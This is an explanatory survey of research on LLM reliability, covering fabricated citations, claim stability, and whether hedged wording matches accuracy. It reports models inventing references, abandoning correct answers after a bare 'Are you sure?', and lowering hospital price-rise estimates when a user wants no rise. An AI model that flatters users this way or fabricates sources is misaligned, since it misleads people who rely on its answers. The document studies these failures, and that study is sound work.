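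Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time, and 21% of the references it supplied were fabricated. The small model Ministral 3B had the highest rate, 98%. The test was hard because it asked for complete details and because 50 of the 69 passages had contained a fabricated reference when published. The models rarely repeated those fabrications and usually invented new ones.

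References to genuine papers often contained errors, most of them in the author list. When the title and identifier were right, the journal was correct in 97% of cases and the year in 96%, but the author list in only 52%. Models typically named the first author correctly and invented the co-authors. Checking titles alone would make Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look about equal, because they identified genuine papers in 78% and 77% of responses, but only 55% and 20% of their responses were correct in every field.

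Web search reduces the number of invented sources but doesn't eliminate them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from ten systems, mostly models from 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had no copy of the page. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of links were hallucinated. They regard these figures as lower bounds, but the measure also counts links to genuine pages that disappeared before the archive saved them, which pushes the figures up.

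Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool that tests links, and the share of dead links fell from 5–16% to below 1%. About 10–20% of the links remained unclassified, mostly because websites blocked the program or had paywalls.

Sources that don't support the claim are a larger problem in systems that search. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models wrote research reports using web search. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of sources were on the right topic, but an LLM judge found that the source supported the claim in only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of cases. When the limit on tool calls was raised from two to 150, this share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

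These figures probably make the models' citations look worse than they are. When a citation follows several sentences that have none, the program applies it to all of them, so a sentence can fail because it is checked against a source cited only for a later sentence. The researchers also checked only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand. Still, such errors alone can't easily explain so large a gap between the share of links that work and the share of claims that are supported.

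Correct answers can also cite sources that don't fully support them. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In early 2026, about 91% answered the question correctly, but the cited text supported only 67% of the claims. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, even as accuracy improved. Oumi used its own model as the judge and compared claims only with the text fragments that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on a page would not count.

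### Audits of papers and court filings

Tests of models can't show how many invented references people publish. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026) audited about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the audit, reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers in its release *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of these papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

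Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, reported much higher numbers. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, the archive that the biomedical audit used. Some genuine references never match a database, so they counted only the excess over the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences and law. Extending the trend to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

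For PubMed Central, that is about one reference in 370, while the biomedical audit found one in 24,000 over its whole period. The increase over time explains part of the difference. The audit also confirmed fabrications individually and examined only references with an identifier, so it missed invented references without one. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues includes those, but it cannot show which references are invented, and any other cause of unmatched titles that grew after 2022 would inflate it. The smaller number is therefore better treated as a minimum and the larger one as an estimate of the total. Neither proves that a language model invented any particular reference, since paper mills and dishonest authors also invent references.

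Peer review does not stop hallucinated references from being published. Zhao and colleagues followed preprints from the biology server bioRxiv to their journal versions and found that 85% of the hallucinated references remained. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the detection company GPTZero identified 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

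In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York attorney for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One incident doesn't show how often language models invent citations, and even a full list of sanctions would omit filings that nobody checked.

### A real source for a false claim

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly made the eyes sore and darkened the skin around them. The team described it in a blog post and two preprints with fake authors. The hoax was easy to spot because the lead author's university did not exist and the team thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" in one preprint. Chatbots still repeated the claim. Microsoft Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to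 excessive exposure to blue light.

Suppose a chatbot makes this claim and cites one of the preprints. The preprint exists, and its title, listed authors and date match the citation. Its text supports the claim, and nothing else in the answer contradicts the claim. The answer passes all three tests and has perfect citation recall and precision, even though the disease is not real.

A second source might not have helped, because a peer-reviewed article in *Cureus*, since retracted, cited one of the preprints. A chatbot could therefore have offered two sources that both relied on the same hoax. The preprints now carry retraction notices too, which a program can look up, but a reader in 2024 would have had to judge whether the source was reliable.

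## Can the stability of a claim be measured?

A model can drop a true claim when the user objects, even after citing a reliable source for it, or keep a false claim no matter how often the user objects.

### Four kinds of stability

Tests of claim stability differ in what the researcher changes.

| Kind of stability | What changes | A simple measure |
|---|---|---|
| Across samples | The random draw | Probability that two samples give the same answer |
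| Across phrasings | The wording or layout of the question | Probability that two phrasings get the same answer |
| Across contexts | Other text in the prompt | Share of accepted statements that the model still accepts |
| Under pressure | The user's objections or stated wishes | Share of answers that the model keeps |

Ten samples form 45 pairs. If the samples fall into groups of seven, two and one, and only samples in the same group agree, then 22 pairs agree and the stability across samples is 22/45, or 0.49. To measure stability across contexts and under pressure, researchers often report the share of claims that the model drops. If a model accepts 80 statements as true and stops accepting 20 of them when the prompt contains extra text, it has dropped 25% of its claims.

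A model can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another. For example, repeated samples are almost identical at a temperature of 0. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) ran seven models at that setting and showed them arguments for wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers.

A stability figure therefore means little unless readers know which kind of stability it measures. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) uses "epistemic stability" for procedures that give consistent, repeatable and defensible results over many runs, which is mainly stability across samples. Repeated sampling and paraphrasing both miss errors that a model makes every time, so the rest of this section deals with context and pressure.

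### Unfamiliar statements in the prompt

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested stability across contexts with a method called P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth). They asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again with 100 other statements placed before the question. The retraction rate is the fraction of the true statements a model accepted at first that it no longer accepted the second time.

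Some of the added statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others were synthetic, with invented names that the models had probably never seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." Neither kind is relevant to where Surat is. The table gives the median retraction rate across the models.

| Added statements | City locations | Word definitions |
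|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with letter patterns like those of real statements | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, with letter patterns like those of fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar statements destabilized the models more than familiar ones did, though this pattern was weaker for statements about medicines. Nobody outside the companies can check what the models were trained on, so familiarity is inferred from how the researchers chose or built the statements.

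The rates are high partly because a change from "true" to "neither" counts as a retraction. A hundred lines about places that do not exist may make "neither" look like the expected answer, even if the model would never say that Surat is outside India. The retracted statements were also often ambiguous or obscure. For 10 of the 21 models, they included names shared by several places, such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru.

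Dies and colleagues ran a corresponding test on the models' hidden states. They trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, then retrained it with the fictional or synthetic statements labelled as true. Fewer than 8% of the true statements changed category, and fewer than 2% of those about cities. This test changes the labels the probe learns from, not the text the model reads, so it does not measure the same thing as how often the models' answers change. The low percentages therefore do not establish that the models keep a belief internally while changing their answers.

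### Graded belief stability

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) adapts the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief. It tests a belief against one statement at a time, whereas P-StaT adds a hundred statements at once.

A simpler theory, the Lockean thesis, holds that a person believes a claim if they give it a probability above some threshold. Leitgeb adds that the probability must stay above the threshold when the person supposes any proposition they do not disbelieve. Suppose someone is 85% sure that Oslo is in Norway but does not disbelieve that it is in Sweden. If they suppose that it is in Sweden, the probability that it is in Norway falls to zero, so their belief meets the Lockean condition but not Leitgeb's.

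Under Leitgeb's condition a single failure is enough to make a belief unstable. Dies and colleagues turn it into a score between 0 and 1. Let X be the set of all propositions, other than P, that the model does not disbelieve, and let t be the threshold. The graded stability of a belief P is

γ(P) = |{x in X : Pr(P | x) > t}| / |X|.

In the invented example below, X has ten members and t is 0.45. The model assigns "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.85 when no other proposition is taken into account.

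| Proposition x | Status | Probability of "Oslo is in Norway" given x | Above 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Believed | 0.86 | Yes |
| Bergen is in Norway | Believed | 0.91 | Yes |
| Surat is in India | Believed | 0.84 | Yes |
| Lima is in Peru | Believed | 0.85 | Yes |
| Cairo is in Egypt | Believed | 0.85 | Yes |
| Kyoto is in Japan | Believed | 0.83 | Yes |
| Stockholm is in Sweden | Believed | 0.72 | Yes |
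| Norminsk is in Jamoates | Undecided | 0.48 | Yes |
| Eustapor is in Oklanian | Undecided | 0.42 | No |
| Oslo is in Sweden | Undecided | 0.08 | No |

The belief survives eight of the ten suppositions, so γ is 0.8. "Paris is in France" might also have a probability of 0.85 but survive all ten, which would make its γ 1. The score also depends on the threshold. The Oslo belief would score 0.9 with a threshold of 0.40 and 0.7 with a threshold of 0.50.

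Graded stability is computed from a model's hidden states, not its answers. Dies and colleagues train a probe on these states to sort statements into true, false and neither. A "belief" is any statement the probe classifies as true, whether or not it is true. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among these beliefs, so one borderline belief can lower it for all the others. A second probe estimates the conditional probabilities from the hidden states for sentences of the form "Given x, P."

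The absolute scores depend heavily on how the chosen logic treats a conditional whose condition is false, which it counts as "neither". Suppose P has a 0.60 probability of being true, and an unrelated x has a 0.30 probability of being false. Even a perfectly coherent model would give "if x, then P" a probability of only 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 of being true. That is below the threshold of 0.45, although x is irrelevant to P. An alternative version of the measure leaves out the "neither" share, and most of its scores are close to 1. The two versions' rankings of beliefs correlated positively in every setting, so the rankings are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

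The researchers computed γ for 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about city locations, medical indications and word definitions. They then tried to predict γ from the probability of the belief alone. On statements not used in the fitting, the median R² across models (the share of the variation that the prediction explains) was 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for medicines and 0.47 for words. How strongly a model held a belief therefore typically left more than half of the variation in γ unexplained.

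Some of that remainder could be noise, but noise specific to one model would not recur in others. After the researchers removed the part that belief probability predicts, 99% of the correlations between pairs of models were positive, with medians of 0.23 to 0.31, so different models tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs. However, all the models received the same statements and the same kind of probe, so a statement could look fragile in every model just because it was awkwardly worded. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't rule this out.

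They also checked whether γ predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, asked each model whether the statements were true, and objected three times with lines such as "I'm not convinced." None of the objections gave a reason. If u₀ is the probability of the model's initial answer and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are its probabilities after each objection, the movement is

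M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3.

The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models in each of the three domains. The effect was small, with a median difference in M between 0.011 and 0.026. Of the 36 confidence intervals, one for each combination of model and domain, only 11 lay entirely above zero and one lay entirely below it.

M also doesn't capture the direction of movement. A model whose probabilities run 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 has a movement of 0.05, and so does one whose probabilities run 0.90, 0.95, 0.90, 0.95, although only the first is losing support for its answer. The result shows that γ has some connection with behaviour, but not that fragile beliefs are the ones a model will give up.

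### Answers dropped after a challenge

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A common way to test for it is to ask a model a question, object to its answer and ask again. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) scores the result with two rates. The flip rate is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it changes to correct ones.

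A small Qwen model had a flip rate of 41.8% and a recovery rate of 12.5%. A small Llama model had rates of 43.1% and 14.0%. If the Qwen model began with 60 correct answers out of 100 and the user challenged all 100, it would lose about 25 correct answers and gain five, so its accuracy would drop from 60% to 40%. Challenging every answer would raise its accuracy only if fewer than 23% of its answers had been right at the start.

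The most damaging objection differed between the two models. "Are you sure?" changed more of Qwen's correct answers than an emotional appeal did, but the emotional appeal changed more of Llama's. A test with only one kind of objection could therefore rank the two models in either order, depending on which objection it used.

Larger models recover better. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing Where* (2026) reports that, across eight models from two families, the ratio of the flip rate to the recovery rate falls with size and reaches about 1 at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Challenges can still lower accuracy when the two rates are equal. If 20% of correct answers flip and 20% of wrong answers recover, a model that is right 80% of the time loses 16 correct answers per 100 questions and gains four.

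A model can also stop defending a correct answer without choosing another, which is called an abandonment. A user may find this less harmful than a confident wrong answer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing Where* compares emotional appeals with simple objections in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The odds of a flip were 0.41 times as high after an emotional appeal as after a simple objection. When abandonments were also counted, the odds were 1.47 times as high, which reverses the ranking. The second difference could easily be chance (p = 0.079), so the reversal is not established, but the result clearly depends on whether abandonments are counted.

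### Separating the challenge from the second question

A model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. A raw flip rate attributes all such changes to the objection. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, correct for this with a control. They replay a conversation that contains a question, the model's answer and one line from the user, then ask for the answer again. In the control they delete the user's line and leave everything else identical. The effect of the line is

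Δ = share of answers changed with the line − share changed without it.

If a model changes 30% of its answers after an objection and 12% without one, the effect of the objection is 18 percentage points. This correction can be large, since in some conditions Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers without an objection. When the conversation contained an answer that the model seldom gave, most models tended to return to their usual answer almost regardless of what the user said. A raw flip rate would wrongly count these changes as giving in to the user.

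Huang and Zhang tested 11 commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly on 240 short moral stories. The user either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the answer without stating one. The table shows how much a fairly confident opinion and a mild dispute each affected four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Dispute without an opinion |
|---|---|---|
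| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini moved most when the user stated an opinion, and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved most when the user merely disputed the answer. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between rankings based on opinions and rankings based on disputes was −0.01. A ranking of models by sycophancy therefore depends on whether the test uses opinions or disputes. The answer format also affects the results. When the model could reply only "yes" or "no", pressure made "no" more likely whichever way the question was worded.

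An average over many questions also hides how much the effect varies between them. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers to each story in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its answers were most divided, and by 17.5 points where all 21 had agreed. There were far more unanimous cases, so they still contributed about half of the total effect in the models most affected by stated opinions. Claude Opus 5 did not move in either case.

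These moral stories have no agreed answers, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily an error. The researchers also used arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a model was correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any working. A flip rate that didn't account for which answers were correct would count both kinds of change the same way.

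### Framing pressure

Pressure can also come before the model answers. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models the same dataset and varied only what the user wanted to find. The data described prices at 50 invented hospitals, some of which had merged. The researchers built in price rises of about 7% to 10% in three of the six departments and none in the rest, so the average rise was 4.17% by the end of the period.

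In one request, the user asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In another, the user said they wanted to show that hospitals do, and in a third, that they do not. Most of the models answered each request 30 times, and the four Google models 15 times. Averaging over these runs helps separate the effect of the request from ordinary variation between runs.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 were among the most accurate models when the request was neutral, but all four gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to show no rise. The pattern was broadly the same when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

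Allen and Peterson summarise this in an integrity score. For each department, they take the mean estimate under the neutral request, μ_N, and the mean under the request to show no rise, μ_P, and compute

compliance = (μ_N − μ_P) / μ_N,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Integrity is the average compliance over the six departments with its sign reversed. If every estimate fell from 4% to 1%, compliance would be 0.75 and integrity −0.75. By this measure the more accurate models tended to have less integrity. Allen and Peterson suggest that the ability to notice different ways of analysing the data, and to read what a user wants, may help a model in one case and mislead it in the other.

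The score is weak evidence for that trade-off. Three departments had no true effect, so a good neutral estimate for them is close to zero, and dividing by it makes trivial changes look large. A shift from 0.1% to −0.1% gives a compliance of about 2, four times that of a drop from 8% to 4%. A model that finds no rise under the neutral request also has little room to lower its estimate. And a model that raises its estimate when asked to show no rise gets a positive score, which looks better than the zero given to a model whose estimate doesn't change. The drop in the four models' overall estimates does not depend on the score, so the evidence for framing pressure is stronger than the evidence for a trade-off with accuracy.

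Allen and Peterson argue that a helpful analyst can present the results sympathetically or add caveats without changing the estimates. They are replying to the possible objection that a user who writes "I want to show" has asked for advocacy, and that the model is only being helpful. Their reply seems right for a reader who relies on the estimates. These models were recent when the study appeared in February 2026, but their developers have since released successors.

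### What stability shows about truth

Whether a high stability score is good depends on the claim. The four invented cases below include one true and one false claim at each level of stability.

| Claim | True? | What the model does | Stability | What it should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Keeps the claim after every challenge | High | The same |
| *Bleak House* was Dickens's last, unfinished novel | No | Keeps the claim after every challenge | High | Correct it or admit doubt |
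| 17 × 23 = 391 | Yes | Drops the claim after "Are you sure?" | Low | Recalculate and keep it |
| 17 × 24 = 418 | No | Changes it to 408 after "Are you sure?" | Low | The same |

Stability can't distinguish the claim about Paris from the one about Dickens, or the two arithmetic answers from each other. But instability can be a useful warning. If a model drops a claim after an objection that contains no argument, the user has a reason to check the claim, whichever answer was right.

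Training a model to be more stable could make it worse, because a model that never changed its answer would have a flip rate of zero but keep every mistake. Dies and colleagues make the same point about γ, which they regard as a description of a model rather than a score to optimise.

### Varying evidence and pressure separately

A good reasoner should change a claim in response to evidence but not in response to mere pressure. A single flip rate can't show whether a model does this. Suppose two models each give 200 wrong answers. The user offers sound corrections to 100 of each model's answers and simply insists that the other 100 are wrong.

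| | Changed after evidence | Changed after pressure alone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 30% |
| Model B | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30% |

Both models change 30% of their answers, but only Model A responds to the quality of the objection. The difference between the first two columns, 40 percentage points for A and zero for B, shows this better than the total. The same comparison is needed for correct answers, where the evidence should confirm what the model said.

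The two influences are hard to separate completely, because an objection can itself be weak evidence. Suppose users ask "Are you sure?" after 40% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The question then halves the odds that an answer is right. A 90% chance of being right falls to 82%, and a 60% chance falls to 43%. On a yes-or-no question, a model could reasonably keep an answer that started at 90% and reconsider one that started at 60%. For this reason, some of the movement that Huang and Zhang found where a model's own answers were divided may be defensible. Changing an answer that the model gave in all 21 samples is harder to defend.

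Another way to isolate the effect of evidence is to remove the social cue. Nikeghbal and colleagues had models write arguments for wrong options in multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In a new session, a model answered the question. If it was right, they showed it one of the arguments, without any complaint from a user, and asked again. The flip rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. On average, ten-sentence arguments changed only slightly more answers than one-sentence arguments (50.2% against 48.4%).

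The researchers also kept each argument the same but told the model it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. This raised the flip rate in all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average and by 18.7 in Qwen3.5-4B. Better reasoning in the argument can't explain the extra flips, though a model might treat its own earlier conclusion as modest evidence.

Every argument in this test supports a wrong answer. A model that ignored all arguments would get a perfect score, so the test measures resistance to bad arguments but not openness to good ones. Nikeghbal and colleagues mention a two-turn benchmark by Saadat and Nemzer (2026) that distinguishes justified revisions from unjustified ones, which comes closer to measuring both.

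| Design | What happens to the pressure | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhang | It varies in kind and strength, with a control | It stays the same |
| Allen and Peterson | It varies in direction, with a neutral request | It stays the same |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | There is little, apart from the label on the argument | Arguments vary, but all support wrong answers |
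| Dies and colleagues, P-StaT | There is none | The added statements are irrelevant |
| Dies and colleagues, graded stability | The model receives three mild objections | It stays the same |

The designs by Huang and Zhang and by Allen and Peterson isolate the effect of user pressure best, because they vary the pressure while keeping the evidence the same. Neither tests whether a model changes its claim when the evidence changes. In the experiment described earlier, Abbas and colleagues changed the evidence by altering dates in retrieved passages, without adding any pressure from a user.

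A complete test would vary both the evidence and the request. Researchers could extend the hospital study by adding a second dataset in which prices did not rise and making all three requests with each dataset. A sound analyst's estimates would differ between the datasets but not between the requests.

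## Does the wording of an answer match how likely it is to be right?

A person who reads a single answer cannot see whether the model would repeat it or defend it. They mostly have the wording to go by, and a model can write "this is certainly the case" about a guess. Three quantities can come apart here:

- Assertiveness is how confident the answer sounds to a reader. Some researchers call it decisiveness.
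- Model confidence is the probability that the model attaches to its answer. The model may state a figure when asked, or researchers may estimate one from token probabilities or from agreement between samples.
- Accuracy is the share of such answers that are correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in a tone that readers take to mean "95% sure". Its token probabilities average 75%, and 60 of the answers are correct. The wording overstates the model's confidence by 20 percentage points, and that confidence overstates its accuracy by another 15. Even if the wording matched the model's confidence exactly, readers would still overestimate its accuracy by 15 points.

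### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compute it by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) |confₘ − accₘ|,

where N is the number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. The Brier score works answer by answer. If pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is correct, and yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

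Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both calibration error and the Brier score. In an invented example, a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are correct. All ten fall into one bin, so the calibration error is |0.90 − 0.60| = 0.30. Each correct answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The table compares this with two other ways of stating confidence in the same answers.

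| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the six correct, 10% for the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

AUROC measures how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Stating 60% for every answer gives perfect calibration but doesn't help a reader find the four wrong answers. The mixed statements have a worse calibration error but completely separate correct answers from wrong ones, which the Brier score reflects.

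Ten answers are too few to estimate calibration precisely. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% confidence in each of ten answers would get exactly nine right only 39% of the time, so it would usually show some calibration error by chance. It would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

### Measuring assertiveness

To calculate such figures for ordinary prose, researchers need to measure how confident it sounds. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues developed a measure for this in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025). Their subject is much narrower than the title suggests. They study the mismatch between a model's assertiveness and its internal certainty, which they call "epistemic miscalibration".

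Researchers collected 800 texts in equal numbers from five sources: newspaper comments, Reddit debates, persuasive arguments, statements about scientific findings, and Llama 3 8B's explanations of whether political claims were true. Fourteen people rated how assertive each text was, from 0 (hesitant) to 10 (leaving no room for doubt). Each person's ratings correlated with the average at between 0.50 and 0.81, so people only partly agree on how assertive a text is.

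Ghafouri and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to predict the ratings. They report that this cut the mean squared error by more than half compared with earlier measures. The gain was smaller on types of text left out of training. The error there averaged 1.08 over the five sources, 37% lower than the 1.71 for an earlier model built for science writing.

The special training may not be necessary. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash written instructions for rating the same 800 texts. They report an error of 0.64, compared with about 0.72 for the trained measure. The comparison is rough because the trained measure's figure comes from only part of the data.

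### The gap between assertiveness and certainty

Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether political statements already rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact were true, and explain its verdicts. Its certainty scores were well calibrated, so about half of the statements with a score near 50% were true. But the assertiveness of its explanations correlated at only 0.3 with these scores. The researchers concluded that the explanations often sounded much more certain than the scores warranted, which would also make their tone a poor guide to accuracy.

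The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because an appendix defines certainty as the probability that the statement is true. If a model gives a statement a 3% chance of being true, its answer should firmly deny the statement. For three statements with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%, a well-calibrated model's answers would be firm, tentative and firm, and the correlation would be zero. One of the study's examples of poor calibration has a certainty of 0.03 and an assertiveness of 0.68, but the answer disputes a claim about hospital costs in Florida, which fits a low probability that the claim is true. The distance of the probability from 50% would have been a better measure of certainty.

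A correlation also misses consistent exaggeration, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's answers sound 95%, 90% and 85% certain but have a 60%, 50% and 40% chance of being right, the correlation is perfect even though every answer sounds far too confident.

For the human check, 467 people in the United States each rated four explanations. Some were in their original wording, and others had been rewritten by GPT-4o to sound either more or less assertive. The ratings correlated with the trained measure at 0.59, which supports the measure, but the correlation fell to 0.05 among the less assertive versions. The measure can therefore distinguish assertive text from unassertive text, but it may not rank unassertive texts reliably.

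Certainty correlated at only 0.05 with the trained measure and 0.15 with the human ratings, partly because GPT-4o's rewriting changed the tone without regard to certainty. Among the original explanations, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.19, neither clearly different from zero.

The models in this study were GPT-4, GPT-4o and small Llama 3 models, and newer ones have replaced them all. The study's rated texts and method are now more useful than the size of the gap it found.

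### Do models use uncertainty phrases consistently?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still reserve it for one level of confidence. Its wording would then be informative to anyone who learnt the code. Liu and Cohan tested this in May 2026 with 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and five sizes of Qwen3, on 11 datasets. Their procedure had four steps:

1. The model answers a question briefly, with instructions to express its uncertainty using at most one hedge per sentence.
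2. It answers the same question 20 more times. An LLM judge compares each sentence of the first answer with these samples, much as in SelfCheckGPT, and the share that agrees is the model's confidence in the sentence.
3. For each phrase that appears at least ten times, the researchers average the confidence of the sentences containing it. Sentences without a hedge form a group of their own.
4. They check how well these averages predict the model's confidence on new questions.

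If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, its average confidence is 0.7. These averages were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a reader who had learnt what its phrases meant in one subject could be badly wrong in another.

Most models seemed to rank their phrases similarly across datasets, but much of the similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. The table shows the average rank correlation between datasets for five models, where 1 means the order was the same in every dataset.

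| Model | With unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is therefore more informative than which hedge it contains. An earlier study, *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), also found that models had trouble keeping such phrases distinct and ranking them consistently.

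The phrases also had very similar averages, with a standard deviation of 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This similarity probably explains some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's low errors (0.08 and 0.12), because confidence is easy to predict if it is about the same for every phrase. Larger models tended to use phrases more stably but distinguish between them less. Telling four of the models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty reduced the differences between phrases further.

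These results measure confidence by agreement between samples, so a misconception that a model repeats in every sample counts as complete confidence. The models were also asked to hedge and to keep their answers short, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they may use hedging phrases differently in ordinary conversations.

### How readers respond to hedges and long explanations

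People broadly agree on what common hedges mean. In a survey that Liu and Cohan cite, the median probability people assigned was 95% for "almost certain", 70% for "probably" and 20% for "unlikely". Individual readings still vary, and the middle half of responses for "we believe" ran from 65% to 85%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses average readings of 35 expressions, taken from a 2022 review, to choose a hedge that fits a model's confidence.

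Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now outdated, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, people generally overestimated accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct. People may overestimate accuracy less in everyday use, where more of the answers are right.

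The same study varied the length and tone of the explanations. People trusted answers less when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

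Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the tone matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right from wrong answers more clearly, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them find a better one.

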